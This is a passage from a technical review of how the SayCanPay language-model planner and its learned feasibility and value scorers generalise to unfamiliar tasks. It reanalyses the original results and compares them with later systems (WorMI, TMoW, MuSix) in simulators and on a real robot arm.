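| Flan-T5, both scorers (94 → 18) | 24% | 15% |
| Vicuna, feasibility model (30 → 10) | 17% | 10% |
| Vicuna, both scorers (30 → 6) | 24% | 15% |

The two language models lost very different numbers of points, but the implied error rates are nearly equal. One would expect this if the same faulty scorers spoiled a similar share of each model's good plans.

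Extra steps at the same error rate would not have had this effect. A 96% success rate over six steps implies an error rate of about 0.7% per step, and at that rate a ten-step plan would still succeed 93% of the time. Flan-T5 alone came close to this, at 94%. The planner with the feasibility model also started from 96%, so its error rate per step must have risen sharply on the new episodes. The colours, histories longer than any in the training plans, or both could have caused the rise.

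The assumptions are rough. If the feasibility model mishandles particular colours, its errors will cluster in the episodes that contain them. The model could then make no errors in 28% of the episodes that Flan-T5 solves and fail in all the rest, and the overall result would be the same. If the planner can undo some mistakes within the step limit, the true error rate is higher than the estimate in the table.

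### Where the scorers kept their value

The BabyAI results with Flan-T5 suggest the opposite. Under greedy search, the proposer alone succeeded in none of the 100 familiar episodes and one of the 100 unfamiliar ones. Success rates were 30% and 28% with the feasibility model added, and 36% and 28% with both scorers. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance. Almost all the successes on both splits depended on the scorers, which were trained on only 400 expert plans and still worked with extra rooms and distracting objects.

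The Vicuna results in BabyAI show why the control without scorers is needed to judge the scorers. Under beam search, the full system fell from 94% to 10%, the largest fall in the table. Vicuna without scorers also fell, from 72% to 9%, so three quarters of the full system's decline had a cause other than the scorers. The team trained one pair of scorers per task and used it with both language models, and the same pair worked with Flan-T5. Vicuna therefore probably stopped proposing the right steps, which left the scorers unable to choose them. Flan-T5 also had a slight advantage because it proposed eight candidates per step in BabyAI, while Vicuna proposed six.

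In one odd BabyAI result, Flan-T5 with the feasibility model succeeded on 28% of unfamiliar episodes under greedy search but 15% under beam search, although beam search did slightly better on familiar episodes. The undetermined scale of the feasibility scores, which affects only beam search, could cause this. However, the result comes from a single combination of settings, and the effect disappeared when the value model was added.

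For the Tower of Hanoi, the result depends on the search method. With Vicuna and greedy search, the proposer alone fell from 48% on familiar puzzles to 30% on unfamiliar ones, while the planner with the feasibility model fell from 48% to 18%. With beam search, the proposer fell from 54% to 27%, the planner with the feasibility model from 68% to 34%, and the full system from 70% to 34%, so all three lost about half their successes. The full system lost more percentage points than the proposer (36 against 27) but still solved more of the unfamiliar puzzles, which matters more to someone choosing a planner for new puzzles. However, that seven-point advantage could be due to chance.

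The scores for one Tower of Hanoi step, given in an appendix, show how little the value model sometimes contributes. A brown disk lies on a yellow one, and the goal is to move the yellow disk to rod 3. The feasibility model gives 0.92 and 0.93 to moving the brown disk to rod 2 or rod 3, and 0.00 to every move of the yellow disk. Rod 2 is the better choice because a brown disk on rod 3 would be in the way, but the value model scores it only slightly higher, at 0.08 against 0.06. On the unfamiliar puzzles, Vicuna and Flan-T5 did no better with both scorers than with the feasibility model alone, under either search method.

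In VirtualHome, the three planners that used Vicuna with beam search each succeeded in 5 of the 20 unfamiliar episodes. With so few episodes, the 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 47%, so the scorers could have helped or harmed considerably without the results showing it. With Flan-T5 and greedy search, success with the feasibility model fell from 30% in familiar episodes to 0 of 20 in unfamiliar ones. If the true rate were still 30%, a result of zero would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. This counts somewhat against the idea that the feasibility model had learned preconditions that carry over to any activity. However, Flan-T5 may also have stopped proposing useful steps, and the control can't show whether it did because Flan-T5 alone succeeded in no episodes in either split.

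The results show no sign that unseen activities hurt the value model more than the feasibility model, although the value model's training targets gave reason to expect this. Adding the value model raised Flan-T5's successes from 0 to 3 under greedy search and from 3 to 5 under beam search, though differences this small may be due to chance.

### The authors' summary against the sixteen comparisons

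Hazra and colleagues report that both scored planners improve on the proposer overall in the generalisation tests, with "a noticeable drop in performance" for Ravens. Based on that drop, they hypothesise that the scorers fail to generalise in certain environments, and they list the scorers' limited adaptability to new data among the method's main weaknesses.

The claim of an overall improvement is hard to reconcile with the table. Across the sixteen combinations of task, language model and search, adding the feasibility model raised success on familiar episodes in twelve and left it unchanged in four. On unfamiliar episodes, it raised success in seven, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in six. Using both the feasibility and value models raised success in eight, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in six. All the losses occurred in the two Ravens tasks.

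Averages make the disagreement easier to locate. Each row below is a plain average of success rates, in per cent:

| Settings | Proposer alone | With feasibility model | With both scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, all sixteen | 44.5 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| Unfamiliar, all sixteen | 25.4 | 17.4 | 19.1 |
| Unfamiliar, without Flan-T5 on blocks in bowls | 15.5 | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Unfamiliar, BabyAI and VirtualHome only | 6.5 | 14.3 | 19.8 |

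The paper's summary fits the results for BabyAI and VirtualHome. Across all four tasks, the scorers lowered average success on unfamiliar episodes, but whether that average falls or rises depends on one pairing, Flan-T5 with blocks in bowls. The average is also of little practical use, because nobody deploys a planner on an equal mix of these four tasks. The pattern across tasks matters more. The scorers reduced success most where the proposer already did well without them, and increased it most where the proposer almost always failed alone.

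The paper also reports that beam search with both scorers beats greedy search on the generalisation split by 0 to 89%. The 89% gain is for the Tower of Hanoi with Vicuna, where success rose from 18% to 34%. The lower end of the range should be negative, since success on BabyAI with Vicuna fell from 12% to 10%. A separate test with Vicuna varied the number of plans the search keeps. With one, two and three plans, success on unfamiliar episodes was 18%, 36% and 34% for the Tower of Hanoi and 12%, 12% and 10% for BabyAI. Hazra and colleagues saw no clear pattern in these results. One to three plans is probably too narrow a range to show whether a wider search favours overrated steps.

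### A proposer that always offers the right step

A planner can fail because the right step is missing from the candidates, or because the scorers pick a wrong one. To separate the two causes, Hazra and colleagues replaced Vicuna with an oracle that always offers the correct next step and two random distractors. They used greedy search and familiar episodes. The last column shows the error per step, calculated as before, using each task's average plan length.

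| Task | Feasibility model, Vicuna → oracle | Both scorers, Vicuna → oracle | Error per step with oracle and both scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 48 → 88 | 50 → 92 | 2.5% |
| Blocks in bowls | 52 → 70 | 54 → 75 | 4.6% |
| BabyAI | 81 → 90 | 88 → 92 | 1.2% |
| VirtualHome | 49 → 60 | 52 → 64 | 7.3% |

The team concludes that a better language model would improve planning, and the results for familiar episodes support this, most strongly in the Tower of Hanoi. But the scorers also made mistakes in familiar episodes. In blocks in bowls, a quarter of the plans failed even though the options always included the right step and only two random alternatives.

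With the same two scorers on the same task, Flan-T5 succeeded in 96% of familiar episodes, while the oracle proposer, which was supposed to be perfect, succeeded in 75%. This is probably because Flan-T5 also supplies probabilities, and its strong preference for the right step outweighed the scorers' errors. If the oracle rated its three candidates equally, the scorers alone determined the choice among them. The 96% in the familiar blocks-in-bowls episodes is therefore mostly due to Flan-T5 and is little evidence of the scorers' accuracy.

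The scorers' errors help explain the collapse on unfamiliar colours. The scorers were already wrong in perhaps one step in twenty on familiar boards, but Flan-T5's confidence in the right steps outweighed those errors. On the new boards the errors must have become larger or more frequent, until the product of the three scores favoured wrong steps that Flan-T5 alone would have rejected. A better proposer can't do much about this, since Flan-T5 was already succeeding 94% of the time. Language models have improved greatly since Vicuna and Flan-T5, so a planner built today would more often start with a model that already does well on its task, as Flan-T5 did here. Adding a scorer could then improve results only slightly but could make them much worse.

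Hazra and colleagues ran the oracle only on familiar episodes. Running it on the generalisation split would have measured the scorers' choices there directly.

### What the split mixes together

In blocks in bowls and BabyAI, the generalisation split changes more than one thing at once. Blocks in bowls has new colours and more blocks, so a failure might come from either change or only from the two combined. BabyAI adds both rooms and distracting objects. Judging by the paper's description, the Tower of Hanoi changes only the number of disks, and the feasibility model did much less harm there than in blocks in bowls. This suggests that the new colours were the main problem but can't establish it, because the two tasks also differ in their rules, plan length and how well the proposers do on them.

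The main results also give only the success of whole plans, not how often each scorer ranked the right step first on unfamiliar inputs or which kinds of mistakes occurred. Handling the wrong objects would suggest memorised colours as the cause, and stopping too soon would suggest the value targets, but the results count both only as failed plans.

The generalisation table also omits plan length, the measure that the value model improved most on familiar episodes. With Vicuna and beam search on blocks in bowls, adding the value model to the feasibility model raised the share of plans that were as short as the expert's from 42% to 56%, while success rose only from 52% to 56%. It is unknown whether the value model also shortens plans when the colours are new.

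The paper's figures give an idea of how noisy its results are. The team measured the success rate on one set of 100 familiar episodes and the share of plans that were both successful and as short as the expert's on another. On a single set, that share could never exceed the success rate. But for the Tower of Hanoi with Vicuna, greedy search and both scorers, the success rate was 50% on the first set, while 58% of plans on the other were both successful and as short as the expert's. Success rates on two sets of the same kind of episode therefore differed by at least eight points. Differences of that size elsewhere in the table deserve little weight, but the losses in blocks in bowls and the gains in BabyAI with Flan-T5 are far larger.

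### Splits that change one thing at a time

A better design would isolate each kind of novelty. *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a design, VIMA-Bench, built on the Ravens simulator, which SayCanPay also uses for its blocks and disks. It contains 17 tabletop tasks with instructions that mix words and pictures. The robot trains on 13 of them, with 50,000 demonstrations of each, and then faces four levels of novelty. The last column of the table applies these levels to a scorer, although VIMA-Bench does not test scorers.

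| Level | What differs from training | What a fall at this level would suggest about a scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only where the objects lie | it depends on particular layouts |
| 2 | new combinations of familiar objects and textures | it memorised combinations |
| 3 | new objects and textures | it depends on having seen the particular object or colour |
| 4 | new tasks with new wording | what it learned is tied to the training goals |

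Levels 2 and 3 would be especially useful for SayCanPay. Suppose the training plans put yellow blocks in grey bowls and red blocks in blue bowls, but never yellow blocks in blue bowls. A feasibility model that had memorised these pairs would fail on new pairs of familiar colours. A model that had learned a rule only for familiar colours would handle the new pairs but fail on an unfamiliar colour such as purple. SayCanPay's generalisation split would show a drop in performance in either case.

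In VIMA-Bench, Jiang and colleagues' model performed only slightly worse at levels 2 and 3 than at level 1, while the performance of the models they compared it with fell by as much as 20%. Every model did much worse on new tasks, though theirs dropped only about half as much as the others. In a separate test, they changed only the number of distracting objects, and their model's performance again fell little. A similar test of a planner in BabyAI would separate the effect of distractors from the effect of extra rooms.

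Results can differ widely between cases even within a well-defined level. The preprint *VIMA* (2022) lists level 4 results by task for three comparison designs, each in seven sizes. Every model scored zero on one of the four new tasks, and none exceeded 2% on another. On the remaining two, all of them scored between 17% and 37%. An average over the four would describe none of them, and there may be similar differences behind the single number reported for VirtualHome's 20 episodes of unseen activities.

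New tasks can also be new to different degrees. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents AGNOSTOS, a benchmark for robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. Models train on 18 tasks and are tested on 23 others. Thirteen of these share some objects or motions with the training tasks, such as cups or stacking, and ten share neither. Zhou and colleagues count no tasks of the second kind in earlier benchmarks, including VIMA-Bench. Each model attempts every unseen task 25 times in each of three test runs, and the benchmark reports the average and the spread between runs.

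As expected, most models scored lower on the ten wholly new tasks. The best existing model overall, π0, succeeded in 21.7% of attempts on the partly familiar tasks and 12.0% on the wholly new ones. However, four of the 17 existing models did better on the wholly new tasks. One of them, RDT, averaged 10.4% on the partly familiar tasks and 14.4% on the new ones, because it succeeded every time on a single new task with a USB device. It averaged about 5% on the other nine. A benchmark can sort tasks by novelty without matching them on difficulty. For a planner with scorers, running the proposer alone on the same episodes partly corrects for this. AGNOSTOS and VIMA-Bench don't need this correction for their own purposes because their models have no separate scorer.

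Plan length needs to be tested separately. *MESA*, a framework by Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, has separate suites for new object positions, new examples of familiar kinds of object, and new kinds of object. Another suite, *MESA*-Composite, chains familiar subtasks into combinations the robot hasn't practised. An equivalent test for SayCanPay would use more blocks in familiar colours. Recording success after each stage would also help. When Zhou and colleagues had a real robot clear a table in three stages, 40% of 20 attempts completed the first stage, 25% the second and 5% the third. Four of the five attempts that reached the last stage therefore failed there, which can't be seen from the final 5% alone.

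For blocks in bowls, four groups of episodes would be enough to separate the effects of colour and length, combining familiar or new colours with three or five blocks. A fifth group could use new pairs of familiar colours. Each group would need a run with the proposer alone, one with the feasibility model added and one with both scorers. If the feasibility model did harm only in the groups with new colours, that would rule out length as the cause. Harm only in the groups with five blocks would rule out colour. A log of the candidates at each step would show whether the right one was among them.

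Such an experiment would need more episodes than Hazra and colleagues used. With success rates near 50% and separate episodes for each planner, 100 episodes per planner are enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points four times out of five. With 20 episodes per planner, the difference would have to be about 44 points to be detected as often, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390. Testing all the planners on the same episodes and comparing their results episode by episode would usually lower that number, and extra episodes are easy to run in simulation.

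## What other groups found on seen and unseen tasks and scenes

The tests so far come from the team that built SayCanPay. Three later papers rebuilt the planner with newer language models and compared it with their own systems. *World Model Implanting for Test-time Adaptation of Embodied Agents* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2025) introduced WorMI, *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) introduced TMoW, and *Multi-scale Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Evolving Environments* (Jang, Rho and colleagues, 2026) introduced MuSix. All three papers come from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea and share three authors, so they are not three independent replications.

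The rebuilt planners also differ from the one that Hazra and colleagues tested:

| | Original | WorMI and TMoW papers | MuSix paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Vicuna or Flan-T5, with no further training | Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters, with no further training | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned |
| Feasibility | trained BERT model | correct answers from the environment | no trained model |
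| Value model | trained BERT model | trained Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned |
| Input at each step | goal, starting situation, steps so far | goal and a new observation | goal and a new camera image |

The most important change is in how feasibility is determined. In the original blocks-in-bowls results, the trained feasibility model caused most of the drop in performance on unfamiliar episodes. In the WorMI and TMoW simulations, the planner receives the list of possible actions from the simulator, so this source of error is absent. The MuSix version adds the log-probabilities from the proposer and the value model, and a separate rule blocks some actions. All three papers test whether a planner that relies on a learned value model still works in unfamiliar cases, but none tests a learned feasibility model. The value model's task is also easier, because it receives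 a new observation at each step and no longer has to infer the agent's state from a list of past steps.

### New scenes and new tasks

Yoo and colleagues collected 1,023 VirtualHome episodes covering 78 instructions, such as "turn on tv" and "put apple on desk". They trained on 16 of the instructions and 6 of the 20 houses. In ALFWorld, they left two of the six kinds of task and one of the four kinds of scene out of the training demonstrations.

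The comparison also includes LLM-Planner, which retrieves demonstrations similar to the current case and adds them to the prompt, and a "fine-tuned model", a Llama trained to output the next action directly. The fine-tuned model has 1 billion parameters, the same as the value model. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. For ALFWorld, the figure is the share of subgoals completed, not whole tasks.

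| Environment and system | Familiar tasks and scenes | New scenes | New tasks and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, language model alone | 11.15 | 8.95 | 8.19 |
| VirtualHome, LLM-Planner | 35.67 | 28.55 | 21.45 |
| VirtualHome, fine-tuned model | 58.55 | 53.42 | 42.82 |
| VirtualHome, SayCanPay | 69.88 | 64.74 | 45.71 |
| VirtualHome, WorMI | 85.78 | 80.26 | 66.12 |
| ALFWorld, language model alone | 2.30 | 2.26 | 2.13 |
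| ALFWorld, LLM-Planner | 17.73 | 18.63 | 12.31 |
| ALFWorld, fine-tuned model | 45.72 | 29.26 | 29.40 |
| ALFWorld, SayCanPay | 40.67 | 34.10 | 39.66 |
| ALFWorld, WorMI | 62.51 | 52.67 | 51.67 |

In VirtualHome, SayCanPay and the fine-tuned model each lost only about 5 points in new scenes. When the tasks were new too, SayCanPay lost another 19 points and the fine-tuned model another 11. SayCanPay's lead over the fine-tuned model was 11 points on familiar tasks, whatever the scene, but only 3 on new ones. This fits the prediction from the training targets that a value model's performance should drop more with new goals than with new surroundings. Feasibility errors can't explain the drop on new tasks, since the simulator supplied feasibility information. The proposer might explain some of it, although the language model alone did almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones in new scenes.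 That model is a weak control, however, because it succeeded so rarely.

Some of the new tasks differed only slightly from the training tasks. In one example from Yoo and colleagues, the agent is told to place a plum in a cabinet, and the training data cover placing a plum in the fridge and a mug in the cabinet. All 78 instructions ask the agent to turn something on, open something, or put an object on or inside something. A 19-point loss on tasks like these gives little reason to expect better results on an entirely new kind of activity.

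SayCanPay's average number of steps per episode rose from 14.5 on familiar cases to 19.0 on new tasks and scenes, probably because more episodes failed. The language model alone failed about nine times in ten and averaged 29 steps, so a failed episode probably counts as about 30. On that assumption, SayCanPay's successful episodes averaged about 8 steps on familiar cases and 6 on new ones. They may have become shorter because the planner now succeeded mainly on the easier tasks.

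In ALFWorld, by contrast, SayCanPay lost only 1 point between familiar cases and new tasks in new scenes, while the fine-tuned model lost 16. SayCanPay also did better with new tasks and scenes than with new scenes alone. No other system improved by more than a fraction of a point, so easier tasks aren't an obvious explanation.

Jang, Yoo and colleagues ran a similar comparison but divided the data differently. Ten of the 20 VirtualHome houses were familiar, and every unfamiliar case paired a task and a scene that had not appeared together in training. They also used RLBench, a simulator in which a robot arm handles objects on tables and shelves. Wizwand's leaderboards, compiled from published papers, list SayCanPay's unseen results as 49.53% in *Embodied Task Planning on VirtualHome (unseen domains)* and 42.04% in *Embodied Task Planning on ALFWorld (unseen domains)*.

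| System | VirtualHome, seen → unseen | ALFWorld, seen → unseen | RLBench, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Planner | 50.98 → 36.05 | 11.67 → 8.46 | 35.21 → 19.79 |
| Fine-tuned model | 61.37 → 44.24 | 51.78 → 39.61 | 65.53 → 15.63 |
| SayCanPay | 64.14 → 49.53 | 51.48 → 42.04 | 68.08 → about 38.5 |
| TMoW | 83.61 → 80.16 | 72.05 → 68.83 | 71.89 → 62.75 |

The 38.5% for SayCanPay in RLBench is calculated from the other five figures for the unseen sets and TMoW's average lead over SayCanPay across those three sets, which Jang, Yoo and colleagues report as 27.21 points. Averaging the leads on the seen sets in the same way gives their published figure of 14.61, to within rounding.

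In these experiments, SayCanPay lost fewer points than the fine-tuned model in all three simulators, including VirtualHome, where it had lost more in the WorMI experiments. So whether a planner with a value model loses more points than a fine-tuned language model depends on the split. SayCanPay still outscored both LLM-Planner and the fine-tuned model on every unseen set.

These results show no collapse like the one the scorers caused in blocks in bowls. Correct feasibility information could be the reason, but the proposer was also far weaker. The 3-billion-parameter Llama on its own solved 7% to 11% of VirtualHome cases across the two papers, so a bad score had few good plans to spoil. The experiments can't separate these two explanations.

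### Knowledge from several domains

WorMI and TMoW feed knowledge from several environments into the model that chooses the action, rather than using a scorer to rank finished candidates. Both use world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions.

WorMI has six world models, each a Llama with 1 billion parameters trained on a different part of the data. Each learns to predict the next state, identify feasible actions and copy the expert's action. To decide which models to use in a new house, WorMI compares the objects there with the objects in each model's training data. To avoid comparing every object, it keeps 15 "prototypes" from about 10,200 object descriptions, chosen so that no description lies far from its nearest prototype. WorMI then retrieves the three world models whose prototypes are closest to those of the new house by Wasserstein distance, which measures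 how far one set of points has to move to match another.

The three selected world models and a larger "reasoning model" process the input together. At two of the reasoning model's layers, an attention mechanism combines the internal states of the world models, weighting them according to what the reasoning model is processing. A second attention step converts the result into a form the reasoning model can use and adds it to that model's state. Training changes only these connections, and it uses varying subsets of world models so that the connections also work with new combinations.

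The most useful evidence about generalisation comes from varying the number of world models in VirtualHome. With only the closest model, success was 82.72% on familiar cases and 42.75% on new tasks and scenes. With three, it was 85.78% and 66.12%. Knowledge from one domain was therefore almost enough for familiar cases but transferred poorly to new ones. Combining three domains roughly halved the drop in success from familiar to new cases, but using all six gave only about 48%.

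Using three world models mattered more than which three were used. Three picked at random reached 62.04% success, only 4 points below the three picked by retrieval. The gap widened to 15 points when there were twelve world models to choose from, presumably because more of them were irrelevant. Yoo and colleagues also tried replacing some of the six world models with untrained ones. Replacing one did no harm, but replacing three cut success to 38.03%.

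Some of WorMI's 20-point lead over SayCanPay on unseen VirtualHome cases may come from more training. In the listed settings, SayCanPay's value model gets 200 updates on batches of four examples, while each of WorMI's six world models gets 2,000 updates with the same batch size. In total, WorMI's world models train on 60 times as many examples, not counting the training of the connections. The comparison between one world model and three avoids much of this problem because the world models stay the same.

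### Changing the mixture during a task

TMoW replaces separate world models with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a single Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each adapter learns from one familiar domain, and a router sets how much each one contributes.

The router represents the scene as a graph, with objects as nodes and relations such as "inside" as links. A graph network passes information along the links, so its early layers describe individual objects and its later layers describe the whole scene. Each adapter has a prototype for every layer, the average description of its training domain at that layer. The router compares the current scene with these prototypes, keeps the three most similar adapters and weights them by similarity. Because it does this separately at each layer, TMoW can draw on one domain for objects and another for layout.

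TMoW also adjusts the prototypes while the agent is working, without demonstrations or rewards:

new prototype = (1 − αs) × old prototype + αs × weighted average of all prototypes

Here s is the similarity between the current scene and the prototype, and α sets the speed of adjustment. The average gives more weight to prototypes that resemble the one being changed. If α is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the new prototype is 60% the old one and 40% the average. The new scene's features only determine how far each prototype moves and don't enter the average. The prototypes most similar to the scene shift towards their neighbours, and the router then spreads its weight over a wider range of adapters.

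On unseen VirtualHome cases, this adjustment raised success from 73.30% to 80.74%. It helped when α was 0.5 or higher, but small values did worse than no adjustment. The choice of description mattered far more. A router that used only object descriptions succeeded in 65.25% of cases, while one that used only whole-scene descriptions succeeded in 8.74%, close to the 7.32% for a language model with no training on the task. At least in these houses, the knowledge that transferred was mostly about objects.

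TMoW dropped 3 to 9 points from seen to unseen cases, while SayCanPay dropped 9 to about 30. This suggests that unfamiliar scenes and tasks needn't cause large drops if the system has learned from several related domains. But TMoW differs from SayCanPay in its training, architecture and use of the language model, so the comparison doesn't show which part of SayCanPay caused its larger drop.

### A few demonstrations from the new case

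If a value model fails because its training data lack a task, a few examples of that task should help. Both papers report tests of this in which every system received a few demonstrations from the unfamiliar cases. Wizwand's *Few-shot task expansion on ALFWorld unseen domains 5-shot* lists the five-demonstration ALFWorld results from the TMoW experiments.

| Experiment and system | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations | Familiar cases |
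|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome (WorMI paper), fine-tuned model | 42.82 | 47.22 | 58.55 |
| VirtualHome (WorMI paper), SayCanPay | 45.71 | 49.80 | 69.88 |
| VirtualHome (WorMI paper), WorMI | 66.12 | 78.04 | 85.78 |
| VirtualHome (TMoW paper), fine-tuned model | 44.24 | 54.36 | 61.37 |
| VirtualHome (TMoW paper), SayCanPay | 49.53 | 58.88 | 64.14 |
| VirtualHome (TMoW paper), TMoW | 80.16 | 83.61 | 83.61 |
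| ALFWorld (WorMI paper), fine-tuned model | 29.40 | 29.79 | 45.72 |
| ALFWorld (WorMI paper), SayCanPay | 39.66 | 36.70 | 40.67 |
| ALFWorld (WorMI paper), WorMI | 51.67 | 58.69 | 62.51 |
| ALFWorld (TMoW paper), fine-tuned model | 39.61 | 48.86 | 51.78 |
| ALFWorld (TMoW paper), SayCanPay | 42.04 | 49.34 | 51.48 |
| ALFWorld (TMoW paper), TMoW | 68.83 | 71.88 | 72.05 |

The WorMI and TMoW papers report different results for how much demonstrations help SayCanPay. In VirtualHome, five demonstrations recovered about a sixth of the performance it lost on unfamiliar cases in the WorMI experiments and about two thirds in the TMoW experiments, though the TMoW result has a wide interval of ±10.6 points. Ten demonstrations in the WorMI experiments brought SayCanPay to 56.24%, still 14 points below its result on familiar cases. In ALFWorld, demonstrations made no useful difference in one paper and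 recovered most of the loss in the other.

The fine-tuned model gained slightly more than SayCanPay from five demonstrations in all four comparisons, so there is no sign that a value model adapts especially quickly. The WorMI paper updated its baselines at a fiftieth of their original learning rate, while WorMI adapted at ten times the rate used for the baselines. This difference could explain part of WorMI's larger gain, but it can't explain why SayCanPay improved more in the TMoW paper, which lists the same rate for SayCanPay.

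TMoW initialises a new adapter as a weighted mixture of the existing ones, then trains it on the demonstrations. With one demonstration, this reached 81.56% in VirtualHome, compared with 59.84% for an adapter trained from scratch. TMoW had already reached 80.16% without any demonstrations, so most of the knowledge came from the older domains.

### Larger proposers

SayCanPay's advantage shrinks as the language model grows. Yoo and colleagues tested three sizes on new tasks and scenes in VirtualHome:

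| Size of language model | LLM-Planner | SayCanPay | WorMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.93 | 42.22 | 49.65 |
| 3 billion | 21.45 | 45.71 | 66.12 |
| 11 billion | 51.11 | 49.28 | 71.18 |

LLM-Planner gained 41 points between the smallest and the largest model, while SayCanPay gained only 7. With the largest model, LLM-Planner led by 2 points. That difference is larger than the variation between runs, but the runs don't show whether it would hold for other tasks or houses.

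Yoo and colleagues suggest that SayCanPay depends more on its feasibility and value models than on the language model that proposes actions. The feasibility information was already correct, so the value model is the most likely limit on performance. A poor value score can still outweigh the preferences of a larger language model, much as the feasibility and value scores outweighed Flan-T5's in the blocks-in-bowls task.

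The comparison does not show that the value model held the largest proposer back. LLM-Planner has no scorers, but it also gets relevant demonstrations in its prompt, which SayCanPay's proposer does not, and a larger model may make better use of them. WorMI beat LLM-Planner by 20 points with the largest of the three models, so knowledge from the environment can still help at that size. WorMI lets the language model use that knowledge while choosing a step, whereas SayCanPay applies it afterwards by multiplying in the scores.

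Eleven billion parameters is small by current standards. If the trend in LLM-Planner continues, a planner built around a frontier model would gain even less from a small value model trained on a few hundred episodes. This is an extrapolation from a table that covers one environment and one family of models.

### Long tasks and harder instructions

Yoo and colleagues gave agents sequences of VirtualHome tasks to complete in order. SayCanPay finished 6.54% of the sequences, compared with 19.61% for WorMI and 0.65% for LLM-Planner. SayCanPay completed 39.22% of the individual subgoals. An agent that completed each subgoal independently at that rate would finish a three-subgoal sequence 6% of the time. Accumulated errors could therefore explain SayCanPay's low completion rate even if its value model is no worse on long plans.

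MuSix breaks results down in more detail by type of instruction. Jang, Rho and colleagues used two parts of EmbodiedBench, a set of simulated tests for agents that see through a camera. EB-Habitat covers household chores, and EB-Navigation covers moving to a target.

| Subset | Habitat: LLM-Planner | Habitat: SayCanPay | Habitat: MuSix | Navigation: LLM-Planner | Navigation: SayCanPay | Navigation: MuSix |
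|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 53.33 | 72.00 | 73.33 | 36.80 | 54.40 | 63.20 |
| Common sense | 2.67 | 11.67 | 26.67 | 30.40 | 47.20 | 63.20 |
| Complex instructions | 18.67 | 30.67 | 37.33 | 27.20 | 57.60 | 57.60 |
| Visual appearance | 22.67 | 37.33 | 42.67 | 28.80 | 48.00 | 62.40 |
| Spatial awareness | 30.67 | 37.33 | 36.00 | not used | not used | not used |
| Long horizon | 10.67 | 17.33 | 26.67 | 1.60 | 28.80 | 43.20 |

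These subsets are not strict OOD splits, because Jang, Rho and colleagues trained on the first 35 episodes of every subset and tested on the rest, which leaves 15 episodes per subset in Habitat and 25 in Navigation. SayCanPay had therefore trained on long tasks before the long-horizon test. Its drop from 72.00% to 17.33% in Habitat shows that long tasks are harder, but is little evidence of how it would handle tasks longer than any in training. Measuring that would require training on the base subset alone and testing on the long-horizon one.

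SayCanPay beat LLM-Planner on all eleven subsets. On long tasks in Habitat, SayCanPay kept 24% of its base success rate and LLM-Planner kept a similar 20%. This version of SayCanPay used a discount of 0.9, which gives the first step of a twelve-step plan a value target of 0.31, compared with 0.0036 at a discount of 0.6. But SayCanPay's lead may not be due to the value model, because Jang, Rho and colleagues also fine-tuned its proposer and did not fine-tune LLM-Planner's language model.

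MuSix has 15 world models in three groups, which range from physical detail to more abstract relations. It measures how much the current observation differs from earlier ones in the same episode. Its router sends familiar observations mainly to the models of physical detail and novel ones mainly to the more abstract models. Because the comparison covers only the current episode, a scene unlike anything in training can soon count as familiar. Removing the part of the router that chooses the level of abstraction reduced success in Habitat from 40.44% to 32.22%.

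MuSix also keeps a memory for each group, and these fade at different rates because an object's position goes out of date faster than a general rule. At the published settings, without new information or exchanges between groups, about 3% of a memory would remain after ten steps in the most detailed group, 31% in the middle group and 66% in the most abstract one. In HAZARD, a simulator in which fires and floods spread during the episode, MuSix rescued 43.7% of the objects' value from fires and SayCanPay 41.1%. In floods, both rescued 49.8%. The changing environment therefore did not disadvantage SayCanPay much, although the objects MuSix rescued were less damaged.

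### On a real robot arm

SayCanPay's largest drop between familiar and new cases in these papers occurred on a physical robot. Jang, Yoo and colleagues used a Franka Research 3 arm for household tasks such as pouring and wiping. They prepared 29 episodes in eight scenes, four familiar and four new. Their comparison methods included FLARE, which retrieves similar demonstrations, as LLM-Planner does, and can also revise a plan when an action fails. The MuSix paper used the same type of arm for eight tasks but didn't separate familiar from new scenes.

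| System | TMoW paper, familiar | TMoW paper, new | MuSix paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 57.10 | 36.04 | 24.4 |
| SayCanPay | 52.90 | 7.80 | 58.4 |
| The paper's own system | 91.46 | 74.64 | 56.2 |

SayCanPay lost 45 points in the new scenes, more than twice FLARE's loss of 21. The difference is too large to be explained by variation between runs, but there were few distinct cases. If half of the 29 episodes were new, a success rate of 7.80% is about one success each time the robot went through the new episodes.

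The value model is one of several possible causes. The robot gets its description of the scene from a vision-language model, which can misname or miss an object. FLARE replaces a name that doesn't match anything in view with the most similar object the robot has seen, but SayCanPay has no such step. SayCanPay's feasibility information is also less certain on a real table, where no simulator supplies the correct answer. TMoW succeeded in 74.64% of the new cases, which shows that the robot and its camera were good enough for most of the tasks.

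In the MuSix paper, SayCanPay did best on the real arm, slightly ahead of MuSix and 34 points ahead of FLARE, though its success ranged from 17.5% to 83.3% across the eight tasks. So SayCanPay doesn't fail on real robots in general. Its sharp drop in the TMoW paper may be due to new scenes or to that paper's version of the planner, which used a different language model and didn't fine-tune the proposer.

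### How much the baselines differ between papers

The same baseline can score quite differently even in papers from this one group. On familiar VirtualHome cases, LLM-Planner succeeded 35.67% of the time in the WorMI paper and 50.98% in the TMoW paper. Both papers used a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, 78 instructions and 20 houses, but divided the houses differently. SayCanPay's lead over LLM-Planner was 34 points in one paper and 13 in the other.

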